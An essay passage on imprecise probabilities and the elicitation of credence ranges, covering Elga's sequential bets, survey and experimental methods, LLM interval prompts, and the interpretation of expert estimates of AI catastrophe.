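The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a test that forces people to name a number. As Mahtani describes it in *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, a person states the rate at which they would exchange a prize that depends on an event for a fixed sum, before knowing which side of the exchange they will be on. For heads on a fair coin, they would say 0.5 whenever someone asked. Asked whether a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard, they might say 0.356, but could just as easily have said 0.357 with the same evidence and no mistake in reasoning. Because the answer about the sardines could have been different, the test doesn't reveal a precise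 belief that the person already held.

Ordinary choices reveal even less about what someone believes. A board that holds back its system may think p is above 0.015, or it may have promised a regulator to wait. DiGiovanni argues that people who can't rank their options by total consequences can decide on other grounds, such as moral duties. Joyce argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one can't tell which choices reveal what a person wants without knowing something else about their state of mind.

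A more careful objection is that people can usually say which distributions in their set seem more plausible, and could calculate an average weighted by plausibility. DiGiovanni answers that if the set describes someone's beliefs exhaustively, it is unclear what the weights would mean. This answer does not apply on the partial reading, because an estimator may well have such weights and have left them out. If so, the board should ask for them.

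The board can't avoid the question by giving every distribution equal weight, because the average depends on whether the board thinks in differences or in ratios, as the midpoint of the release range does. The two averages favour different options.

Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, appeals instead to forecasters' record. Their precise estimates on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, which suggests that forcing oneself to name a number captures real information. DiGiovanni responds that giving a range is not the same as picking a number at random, that nobody has tested forecasters on the far future, and that success with estimates to two decimal places doesn't justify using more. Critics of this response note that nobody has tested forecasters on next year's events either, but people still rely on them. The record gives an estimator good reason to try to be precise about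 events like the ones forecasters have already predicted, but weaker reason on questions such as the net effect of an AI pause.

### One number and its resilience

Some forecasters would replace ranges with a single number and its resilience, meaning how far the number would move with more evidence or thought. They could then give a precise probability and still convey how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two people start by considering every bias of a coin equally likely, and one of them sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, but a head on the next toss would raise this to 2/3 for the person who had seen no tosses, and only to 52/103, or about 0.505, for the other.

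Resilience can help the board decide whether to wait. Suppose the estimator puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%, and expects a month of testing to change it to either 0.1%, with probability 3/4, or 1.7%, with probability 1/4. (The possible later values have to average to the present one.) Releasing fully now is worth 0.5. If the board waits, it can release fully in the first case, which is worth 0.9, and hold back in the second, which is worth 0. That plan is worth 0.675, so the test is worth 0.175, minus any loss from the delay. If the estimator were sure that testing would leave the probability at 0.5%, waiting would be worth nothing.

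An estimator with a precise belief therefore gives the board more information by reporting the number and its resilience than by reporting a loose range. The main risk is that listeners take an exact figure as a sign of expertise and ignore the stated resilience.

The proposal works less well for an estimator whose belief is indeterminate. DiGiovanni distinguishes suspending judgement from having an unstable number, since a person may expect some questions to remain indeterminate however long they think. If asked for one number and its expected movement, such a person would have to make up both. The proposal is therefore a good objection to partial ranges from people with precise beliefs, but not to exhaustive ranges.

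### Elga's pair of bets

Elga's own argument is about choices. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other:

- bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false
- bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and your opinion about H won't change between the offers. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, which you give up if you refuse both.

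If your probability for H is x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so a person with a precise probability always accepts at least one bet.

Now suppose your belief is indeterminate and runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5, and bet B's from −7.5 to 10. Judged separately, each bet is optional under both maximality and E-admissibility, so you may refuse both. Elga's argument is:

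1. A perfectly rational person would not refuse both bets.
2. If rational beliefs could be indeterminate, there would be an acceptable rule for acting on them.
3. No acceptable rule forbids refusing both bets.
4. So perfectly rational beliefs are always precise.

Elga admits he has no further argument for premise 1 and invites readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets. Levi accepts that such a person can be rational, because they need not rely on the same distribution in both decisions.

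Most of the paper defends premise 3 by rejecting possible rules:

- **Using the midpoint.** A person whose range is 0.1 to 0.8 would bet as if their probability were 0.45, and pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. If the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is odd that it should justify an exact price.
- **Narrowing the range after each choice.** Refusing bet A would raise your lower probability to 0.6, so that you then accept bet B. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain, although your choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.
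- **Following a plan or judging the whole sequence.** You would have to accept bet B if you had refused bet A, but not if nobody had offered you bet A. Yet accepting bet B has the same consequences in both situations, and you care about nothing else.

### Rules that look ahead

The worst-case rule turned out to be an exception. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), Elga concedes that it escapes the argument, provided that the person thinks ahead. The lowest expected values for the range 0.1 to 0.8 are:

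| Bet A | Bet B | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 5 |
| Accept | Refuse | −5 |
| Refuse | Accept | −7.5 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

Someone who follows the rule can predict that they will accept bet B if and only if they have accepted bet A. At the start, they are therefore in effect choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets.

Chandler proves that this works for any range, as long as the person knows their own beliefs, remembers their choices and is sure of following the rule later. Let a be the lowest probability of H. If a is above 0.4, bet B has a positive expected value under every distribution, so anyone who refused bet A would accept bet B. If a is 0.4 or less, refusing bet A guarantees nothing above 0, while accepting it guarantees at least 5, so the person accepts bet A. Maximality and E-admissibility fail even under these conditions.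 Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that both rules leave the second choice open, so the person can't predict it when making the first.

The exception has a drawback. Elga points out that the worst-case rule can require someone to pay to avoid information. Mahtani tries to repair the original argument by claiming that people with indeterminate beliefs bet unstably and so can't predict their own later choices, whatever rule they follow. This claim is more plausible for someone acting on a whim than for a board that has written its decision rule into its procedures.

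Other replies disagree about how much of the argument is sound. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that the argument's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with indeterminate beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) presents an acceptable rule for the two bets, then a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. Vasco Grilo endorsed the argument's conclusion in a July 2026 post on Elga's paper, and was therefore unconcerned by DiGiovanni's wider argument about impartial goals, which relies on indeterminate beliefs.

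The concession about the worst-case rule means that the two bets alone don't prove that rational belief is always precise. They are still a good reason not to apply maximality to related decisions one at a time.

### The user of a partial report

The two bets pose no problem for an estimator who reports a range of 0.1 to 0.8 but has a precise belief within it. An estimator who believes the probability is 0.7 refuses bet A and accepts bet B, with an expected gain of $7.50. Elga's argument therefore applies to the exhaustive reading of a range but does not apply to the partial reading when the unstated belief is precise.

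The board that receives the report may still face Elga's problem, because it doesn't have the estimator's belief. Let H be the claim that misuse is a greater danger from the new system than loss of control, and suppose the board knows only that the estimator gave H a range of 0.1 to 0.8. The board considers two safety projects at successive meetings. Project A loses 10 if H is true and gains 15 if H is false. Project B gains 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. A board that applies maximality at each meeting may reject both projects and forgo the sure gain of 5 from accepting both.

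By voting on both projects at one meeting, the board can avoid this without learning the estimator's number. Funding both is worth 5 more than funding neither under every distribution, so maximality rules out funding neither. Elga's objection to plans is weaker here because a board can make a binding decision on both projects, while the person in the example can choose only one bet at a time.

The board can't tell from a joint vote whether to fund both projects or only one. Funding only project A is best if the probability of H is below 0.4, funding only project B is best if it is above 0.6, and funding both is best in between. An estimator who believes the probability is 0.7 could tell the board that project B alone has an expected value of 7.5, compared with 5 for both. If the estimator doesn't say so, the board can't gain the extra 2.5 by assuming that a rational estimator must have some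 precise belief, because it still wouldn't know what that belief is.

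## Finding out which reading fits a report

An estimator could arrive at a range of 0.1% to 2% in several ways. They may have thought hard about the risk and have no opinion about where in that range it lies. The interviewer may have stopped too soon, for instance after asking how often each safeguard fails but not whether the failures are related. The estimator may have rounded a belief that runs from 0.12% to 1.8%. Or they may think the risk is below 0.8% and have quoted a higher limit to avoid blame later. The report is exhaustive only in the first case, where the estimator has no further opinion, but the reported range is the same in all four.

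Rounding can make both readings wrong. For example, a range of 0.08% to 2.3% rounds to 0.1% to 2%, which leaves out values the estimator takes seriously.

### Follow-up questions in a survey

A large American survey shows how much a single numerical answer can leave out. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) analysed 1,255 older people's answers about their chance of developing dementia. After each numerical answer, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or rounded. Those who said they had rounded could then answer again with either an exact figure or a range.

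34.8% of people stood by an exact first answer, 14.3% had rounded a precise probability, and 46.5% gave a range, with a median width of 20 percentage points. The other 4.4% did not fit any of these groups. An ordinary survey would have recorded everyone who first said 50% as believing 50%, but only about 28% of them meant exactly that, while 24% had rounded a precise probability and 48% gave a range.

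Many of the people who gave a range after the follow-up chose one that did not contain their first answer. People with precise probabilities also tended to overstate very small ones at first. If experts do the same, a quick answer about a rare catastrophe may be too high. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, by the same three economists, about half of respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale.

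The economists treat the answer after the follow-up as the person's true belief, an assumption they consider reasonable but can't verify. Their questions separate rounding from imprecision but don't show that the final range is exhaustive, because the interviewer didn't ask about values inside it.

A narrow answer can also hide an ambiguity in the question. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) describes a survey in which people had to increase 10% by 50%, which could mean 15% or 60%. Only a minority gave a range covering both. An expert who gives a narrow range for "AI catastrophe" may likewise have settled on one meaning of the phrase without noticing the others.

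### Why ordinary scoring forces a single number

Researchers often pay forecasters for accuracy to encourage honest reports. One common method charges a penalty of (q − o)², where q is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, reporting one's true probability always has a better expected score than any other report.

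A forecaster whose credal set runs from 0.1% to 2% gets no such guidance, because the best report under each probability in the set is that probability. To take part, they have to pick one. Forecasters could instead report ranges and be scored on those, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed rule for scoring ranges can strictly reward honesty. Others had proved similar results earlier.

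The difficulty is easy to see for a yes-or-no event. Suppose an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set.

1. Someone with no idea about the event has a set that runs from 0 to 1, which includes certainty that it will happen and certainty that it won't. The report "0 to 1" must therefore score at least as well as every other report, whatever happens.
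2. Someone who believes exactly 0.3 must expect at least as good a score from reporting "0.3" as from reporting "0 to 1".
3. Since "0 to 1" never scores worse, this is possible only if the two reports get the same score in both outcomes.

The same argument works for any other report that contains a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule gives forecasters no reason to prefer an honest report to a vague one.

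Singh and colleagues avoid this by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user announces several ways of averaging the distributions in a reported set, and the probability of using each. After receiving the report, the user picks one of these methods at random according to those probabilities, acts on the resulting average and pays the forecaster a share of the payoff. Under certain conditions, the forecaster then gets the highest expected payment by reporting an honest set.

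The method would be hard to use for the board's release decision, because the forecaster's payment differs only between reports that can lead to different actions. Ranges of 0.1% to 0.8% and 0.2% to 0.7% both lead to full release however the board averages each range, so the forecaster would earn the same for reporting either.

### Matching an event to a partly known urn

Economists can also infer a range from choices between bets. In the simplest version, they find a person's matching probability, which is the share of red balls in an urn at which the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. If the person has a precise belief and maximises expected value, the matching probability equals their probability for the event.

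If someone has a range, their matching probability also depends on their attitude to ambiguity (unknown odds). Suppose a person values a bet by giving weight α to its lowest probability of winning and 1 − α to its highest, so a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. If their matching probabilities are 0.66 for an event and 0.26 for its opposite, their range for the event could be 0.5 to 0.9 with α = 0.6, or 0.65 to 0.75 with α = 0.9. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether the person has a wide range or a strong dislike of ambiguity.

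Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, solve this by making the urn ambiguous too. At least a share r of its balls are red and at least a share b are blue, and the subject doesn't know the colours of the rest. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the subject indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. The subject's range for the event is then r to 1 − b. For example, a person with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 would match the event to an urn with at least 50% red balls and at least 10% blue. The same α applies to the urn and the event, so the experimenter can find the range without knowing α, unless α is exactly one half.

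Each subject first made a series of choices between bets, while the computer adjusted the urn to get closer to the match. The subject then checked the result with a two-handled slider and could change it. Everyone received €10. The computer also picked one of each subject's choices at random to play for real, and the subject won €20 if the chosen bet paid off.

The 233 subjects were students in or near Paris. In one experiment, 101 of them bet on the colour of the next chip from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, after seeing 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. The other experiments concerned winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, and marks in two entrance exams. Although the method allowed precise answers, all but three subjects had ranges with an average width above zero.

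For each bag, some subjects went through the betting procedure while others simply stated a range. The median widths were:

| Green chips seen in earlier draws | Width from bets | Stated width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The two methods gave similar widths when subjects had seen only four draws. After a hundred draws, stated ranges were much wider than the ranges that governed people's bets. We would expect this if people often state loose limits around a narrower belief, so it supports the partial reading of stated ranges, at least where evidence is plentiful. However, the widths compared for each bag came from different people, and each person's average widths under the two methods were only weakly correlated (0.23).

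The method separates imprecise belief from dislike of ambiguity, which was typically strong (the median α was 0.80). But it assumes that subjects can always rank two bets or judge them equally good. A subject who can't compare two bets still has to choose one, and the calculation treats that choice as a preference.

### Testing whether people can rank two bets

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) studied this inability to rank options, which economists call incomplete preference. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. One question from one round decided whether a student won the prize of 30 Canadian dollars.

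For each shape, the student gave a lower and an upper limit, which could be equal. The computer then drew a lottery with a random chance of winning the same prize. If that chance was above the upper limit, the student played the lottery. If it was below the lower limit, they bet on the shape. If it was between the two, the computer chose between the lottery and the bet with equal probability. In a third question, the student either chose between the two shapes or set the odds and let chance decide.

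A student might want to leave the choice to chance as a hedge, even if they can rank every option. The experiment rules this out in some cases. Suppose a student gives the range 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes:

1. When the lottery offers a 55% chance, the student accepts an even mix of that lottery and the left-hand bet instead of the lottery alone. They do the same with the right-hand bet.
2. If they can rank all the options and like hedging, they must also like an even mix of these two arrangements at least as much as the lottery.
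3. One of the two bets always wins, so an even mix of the bets wins half the time. Mixing that equally with the lottery gives a 52.5% chance of winning.
4. The student would therefore like a 52.5% chance at least as much as a 55% chance of the same prize, which makes no sense.

The student most likely mixed because they couldn't rank the options. Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their choices did not fit even very general models of people who can rank everything and like hedging. In 90% of them, the choices did not fit the more standard models that combine complete preferences with sets of probabilities.

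A simple model of incomplete preference did better. In this model, people prefer one bet to another only if it is better under every distribution in their set, as under maximality, and otherwise they randomise. The average of a student's four limits should then be 0.5, and it was between 0.49 and 0.51 in 51% of the rounds with ranges. Halevy and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test this model.

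Two of the rounds also show the difference between having no opinion and thinking two outcomes equally likely. In one, students compared two squares, and in the other, two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. They bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But for squares, half the students gave exactly 0.5 for both shapes, and 32% gave a range. For rectangles, which required comparing two side lengths at once, only 18% gave 0.5 for both, and 54% gave a range.

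The experiment can miss incomplete preferences, because a student who can't rank the bets may still make choices that fit a complete ranking. It also assumes that students consider each decision separately, since a student who worked out their overall chance of winning would never give a range, whatever they believed. The experiment distinguishes an inability to rank from hedging, but it does not measure the student's full credal set.

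*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Cettolin and Riedl that used a different test. Subjects could choose an even mix of a bet and a lottery, and the experimenters then asked whether they would pay to keep the mix. Someone who values the mix as a hedge should pay a little for it, but someone who chose it because they couldn't decide need not. About half of the subjects chose the mix several times but sometimes refused to pay, which suggests that their preferences were incomplete.

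### Asking a language model for a range

Language models can give a range as easily as a number when someone asks for one. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, tried three ways to obtain one:

- The interval prompt asks, for each possible answer to a question, for the smallest probability of being correct that the model considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. A program checks that the limits are compatible with a probability distribution and repeats the request if they aren't.
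- The credal method asks several models, or one model several times, for ordinary probabilities, and takes the lowest and highest.
- The possibility method asks how plausible each answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, without requiring the scores to add up to 1.

They first tested these on an artificial puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to use examples to work out a rule for scrambling letters. As the number of examples grew, the model made fewer mistakes and its intervals narrowed, but its ordinary confidence scores did not reflect the improvement. When the researchers instead added random lower-case letters, which made several answers acceptable, the intervals hardly changed. The intervals therefore seem to respond to what the model has yet to learn about the rule, and not to randomness that more knowledge would not remove.

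They then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, ordinary test questions. They measured how well each method's uncertainty scores separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a multiple-choice test, the interval prompt scored 0.862 for GPT-5 and 0.786 for Gemini, compared with 0.859 and 0.733 for a plain request for confidence. The interval prompt had the best average rank of ten methods across all the tests, although its advantage for GPT-5 was tiny.

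The models' own answers also agreed most often with the worst-case rule, which here means choosing the answer whose probability has the highest lower limit. The lower limits may reflect what guides a model's choices, or the model may just give a high lower limit to whichever answer it chooses.

These results show that the intervals contain some of the model's information, but not that they contain all of it. The interval prompt elicits outer limits but not which values between them are more credible, so an answer could be accurate and still be partial. By contrast, the credal method's range is more like an inner set, because it comes from five samples per question and a sixth could easily fall outside it.

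It is also unclear what an exhaustive report from a model would have to match. Yang and colleagues studied only what models write, and acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that these statements are roughly rational. Other researchers have estimated uncertainty from a model's internal activations. If such an estimate predicted the model's errors better than the model's stated interval did, the model would contain relevant information that the interval left out. Whether that information counts as a belief depends on whether it affects the model's statements and actions.

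A prompt could reveal that an interval is partial. For example, a model might report 0.2 to 0.6 but consistently bet as though the probability were below 0.35, however the assessor words the offer. No prompt can establish that an interval is exhaustive, because a further prompt might reveal more. The interval also isn't guaranteed to be an outer set, since it might exclude the probability that best explains the model's choices. An assessor should therefore treat a model's interval as evidence about its beliefs, not as a reliable bound on them.

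### A protocol for assessors

The experiments suggest four requests that an assessor could make of an estimator who reports 0.1% to 2%. If the estimator has a firm opinion about any value inside the range, the report was partial. Repeated answers of "I can't say" can't prove that it was exhaustive, but the board only needs to know about the values at which its decision changes.

**The assessor can ask for further comparisons.** In the release example, the best option changes at 0.875% and 1.5%, so the assessor should ask whether the estimator thinks the risk is above or below each of these values. If the estimator answers "below 0.875%", full release is the best option. If the estimator has no opinion about either value, their full belief set must include values below 0.875% and above 1.5%. Maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule then give the same answers as for the reported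 range, so the report can be treated as exhaustive for those three rules, even if the estimator could rule out some values near the ends of the range.

An estimator may form an opinion only because the assessor asked for one. Some people in the dementia survey gave a range that excluded their own first answer, and an expert under pressure may form a view on the spot. The assessor can ask again on another day, in different words, to see whether the answer stays the same. Conversely, "I can't say" may mean only that the estimator is tired of questions.

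The assessor should ask what evidence supports a figure near 0.1%, what supports one near 2%, and why neither outweighs the other. An estimator who can describe serious evidence for each end and explain why they can't weigh it probably has an indeterminate belief. If the only reason for the upper end is "to be safe", the range includes a margin for caution, and the assessor should ask what the range would be without it. The quality of the explanation can mislead, because a clever expert or a language model can produce an argument for almost any figure, and some hunches are reliable even when the estimator can't justify them well.

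**The assessor can offer a slightly improved option.** Suppose the estimator can't choose between keeping the $1,000 catastrophe ticket and selling it for $8, and the assessor raises the offer to $8.10. If the estimator then definitely wants to sell, that suggests a precise belief near 0.8%. Continued hesitation suggests no opinion at that point. But ten cents may be too little to notice, or the belief may be precise but unstable.

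A firm choice can also reflect dislike of ambiguity rather than a belief about the risk. To check, the assessor can offer two further choices with equal prizes. The first is between a bet on catastrophe and a lottery with a 0.8% chance of winning. The second is between a bet against catastrophe and a lottery with a 99.2% chance. Someone who thinks the risk is below 0.8% should take the lottery in the first case and the bet in the second. Someone who takes the lottery both times is avoiding unknown odds. If nobody would survive the catastrophe to settle the bets, they have to remain hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than choices made for real money.

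The assessor can ask the estimator whether the report leaves anything out, and should name the most likely omissions: a best guess, a comparison between two risks, a belief about how safeguard failures are related, or a possible route to catastrophe that the estimate ignored. A "yes" shows that the report was partial, even if confidentiality prevents the estimator from saying more. A considered "no" is the most direct evidence for the exhaustive reading, and the estimator can be held to it if it is in writing. But a "no" can be wrong, because people overlook consequences of their own beliefs, a developer's staff may have reasons to keep quiet, and a language model may answer "no" without reliable access to what it has left out.

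## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe under each reading

In 2023, two groups of forecasters spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their median estimates at the start were 0.1% and 25%. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that some of this 250-fold gap may come from imprecise terms rather than different views about AI.

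### The current figures

Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the original study. Eleven "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction), worked with eleven "concerned" experts to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median probability of existential catastrophe was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned experts. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. When the question covered a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

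The Forecasting Research Institute's newest comparable survey ran in May and June 2026, as part of a series that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a lower bar than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives their median estimates for slow and for rapid AI progress. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) adds their medians with no assumption about progress, and the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

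| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The single figure "5% by 2100" is a partial report of what the experts think, because it leaves out that their median is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

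Lower thresholds for "catastrophe" produce much higher estimates. The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

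### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn suggests that experts divide a total of 1 among three numbers, written [C, N, I]. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that it won't, and I is their ignorance. Two everyday words then get exact meanings:

- belief in catastrophe = C, the strength of the evidence for it
- plausibility of catastrophe = C + I = 1 − N, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it

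For the die with one star, two blanks and three hidden sides, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. For a single source of evidence like this, belief and plausibility work like lower and upper probabilities, but Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when an analyst combines conflicting opinions.

Ignorance about a claim is different from evidence against it. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports a belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the other 0.2 is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

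Suppose one expert is 15% confident of an AI catastrophe and another is 20% confident. An analyst who has only these figures must decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Evidence from either expert is enough to support catastrophe, so the combined belief is:

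0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32

The other 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 is ignorance. Nothing counts against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 0.32 + 0.68 = 1.

If the remainder is certainty against, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the products mean something else:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
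- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042. No ignorance is left, so plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
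| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The figure 0.32 is the lower limit in the top row and the upper limit in the bottom row, because the product 0.68 counts as ignorance in the top row and as agreement against catastrophe in the bottom row.

Dempster's rule gives 0.042, lower than either expert's own figure, because it treats the experts as two independent sources of evidence, each mostly against catastrophe. But experts on AI risk have often read the same papers, and in that situation Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, this means multiplying the matching parts of their estimates, taking the square root of each product, and rescaling. Applied to these figures, it gives a belief of about 0.17 whatever the remainder means, and only the plausibility changes,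 from 1 to 0.17. Much of the gap between 0.32 and 0.042 therefore depends on assuming the experts are independent.

The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules matters less when the experts conflict little. If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance, the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Combined belief is 0.078 under Dempster's rule and 0.076 under Yager's, and plausibility is 0.58 and 0.59, respectively.

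### Declared ignorance and unstated opinions

Deciding what the remainder means is different from choosing between the exhaustive and partial readings, although both decisions concern something the expert didn't say. An expert can declare ignorance and leave nothing out. If the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] states everything the expert thinks, the report is exhaustive and their belief set runs from 0.15 to 1. Another expert might give the same triplet only because nobody asked for evidence against catastrophe. If they would have assigned 0.6 against catastrophe, the report is partial and their belief set runs from 0.15 to 0.4.

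When an expert's estimate of AI catastrophe is given only as "15%", an analyst is safer treating the remaining 85% as ignorance than as the probability that no catastrophe occurs. Treating it as ignorance gives a range of 0.15 to 1, which still contains the expert's estimate if the expert meant an ordinary probability of 15%. But if the expert meant only that the evidence for catastrophe has a strength of 0.15, treating the remainder as probability against catastrophe keeps only the lowest value in the expert's range. The drawback of the safer reading is that its range may be too wide to support a conclusion.

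Public statements about AI risk raise both issues. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. The third group's answer may be complete, in which case the triplet would be [0, 0, 1].

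Geoffrey Hinton's recent comments are harder to classify. According to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He seems to be offering 10% as one value he takes seriously, without excluding others.

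In a post, Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a one-sided range for the risk, ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) criticises the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* for giving a guess the authority of a number. On the exhaustive reading, the post's author would have no opinion on whether the risk is 11% or 99%. Few people who work on the subject are likely to be that undecided, so the partial reading is more plausible.

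### Turning ignorance into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into an ordinary probability with the formula p = C / (C + N). The triplets [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and [0.25, 0.75, 0] both give 0.25, the concerned group's starting figure. Lohn wants policymakers to see the difference between the two triplets. Catastrophe has a plausibility of 0.997 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

However, the formula relies on the strong assumption that the ignorance divides in the same ratio as the evidence, as if the hidden sides of the die were like the visible ones. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but that would give an answer of about 0.5, whether by splitting the 0.996 evenly (0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499) or by using Dempster's rule to combine the triplet with a prior of [0.5, 0.5, 0]. The triplet itself allows any probability from 0.001 to 0.997, and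 nothing in it favours 0.25.

The formula also fails when there is no evidence against catastrophe. The triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] gives a probability of 1 on almost no evidence, and complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], gives 0/0.

Lohn shows that the two groups could have the same belief in catastrophe despite the 250-fold gap between their estimates. If the skeptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the formula gives 0.001 and 0.25, and the groups disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. If they instead split their ignorance evenly, the same triplets give about 0.25 and 0.5, a twofold gap. Someone who splits ignorance evenly and still estimates 0.1% can have an ignorance of at most 0.002, since half of it counts towards catastrophe.

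The figures can't show how much of the gap comes from how the forecasters handled ignorance, because nobody asked them about it. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence. According to Lohn, the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have driven others extinct, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

### Why the spread of answers does not bound the risk

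Surveys of AI researchers produce a range differently, by collecting a single estimate from each respondent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

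If the field's belief set contains every distribution that some researcher takes seriously, these answers are at best a subset of it. Researchers who did not take part may hold views outside the range, and the middle 90% excludes the most extreme answers.

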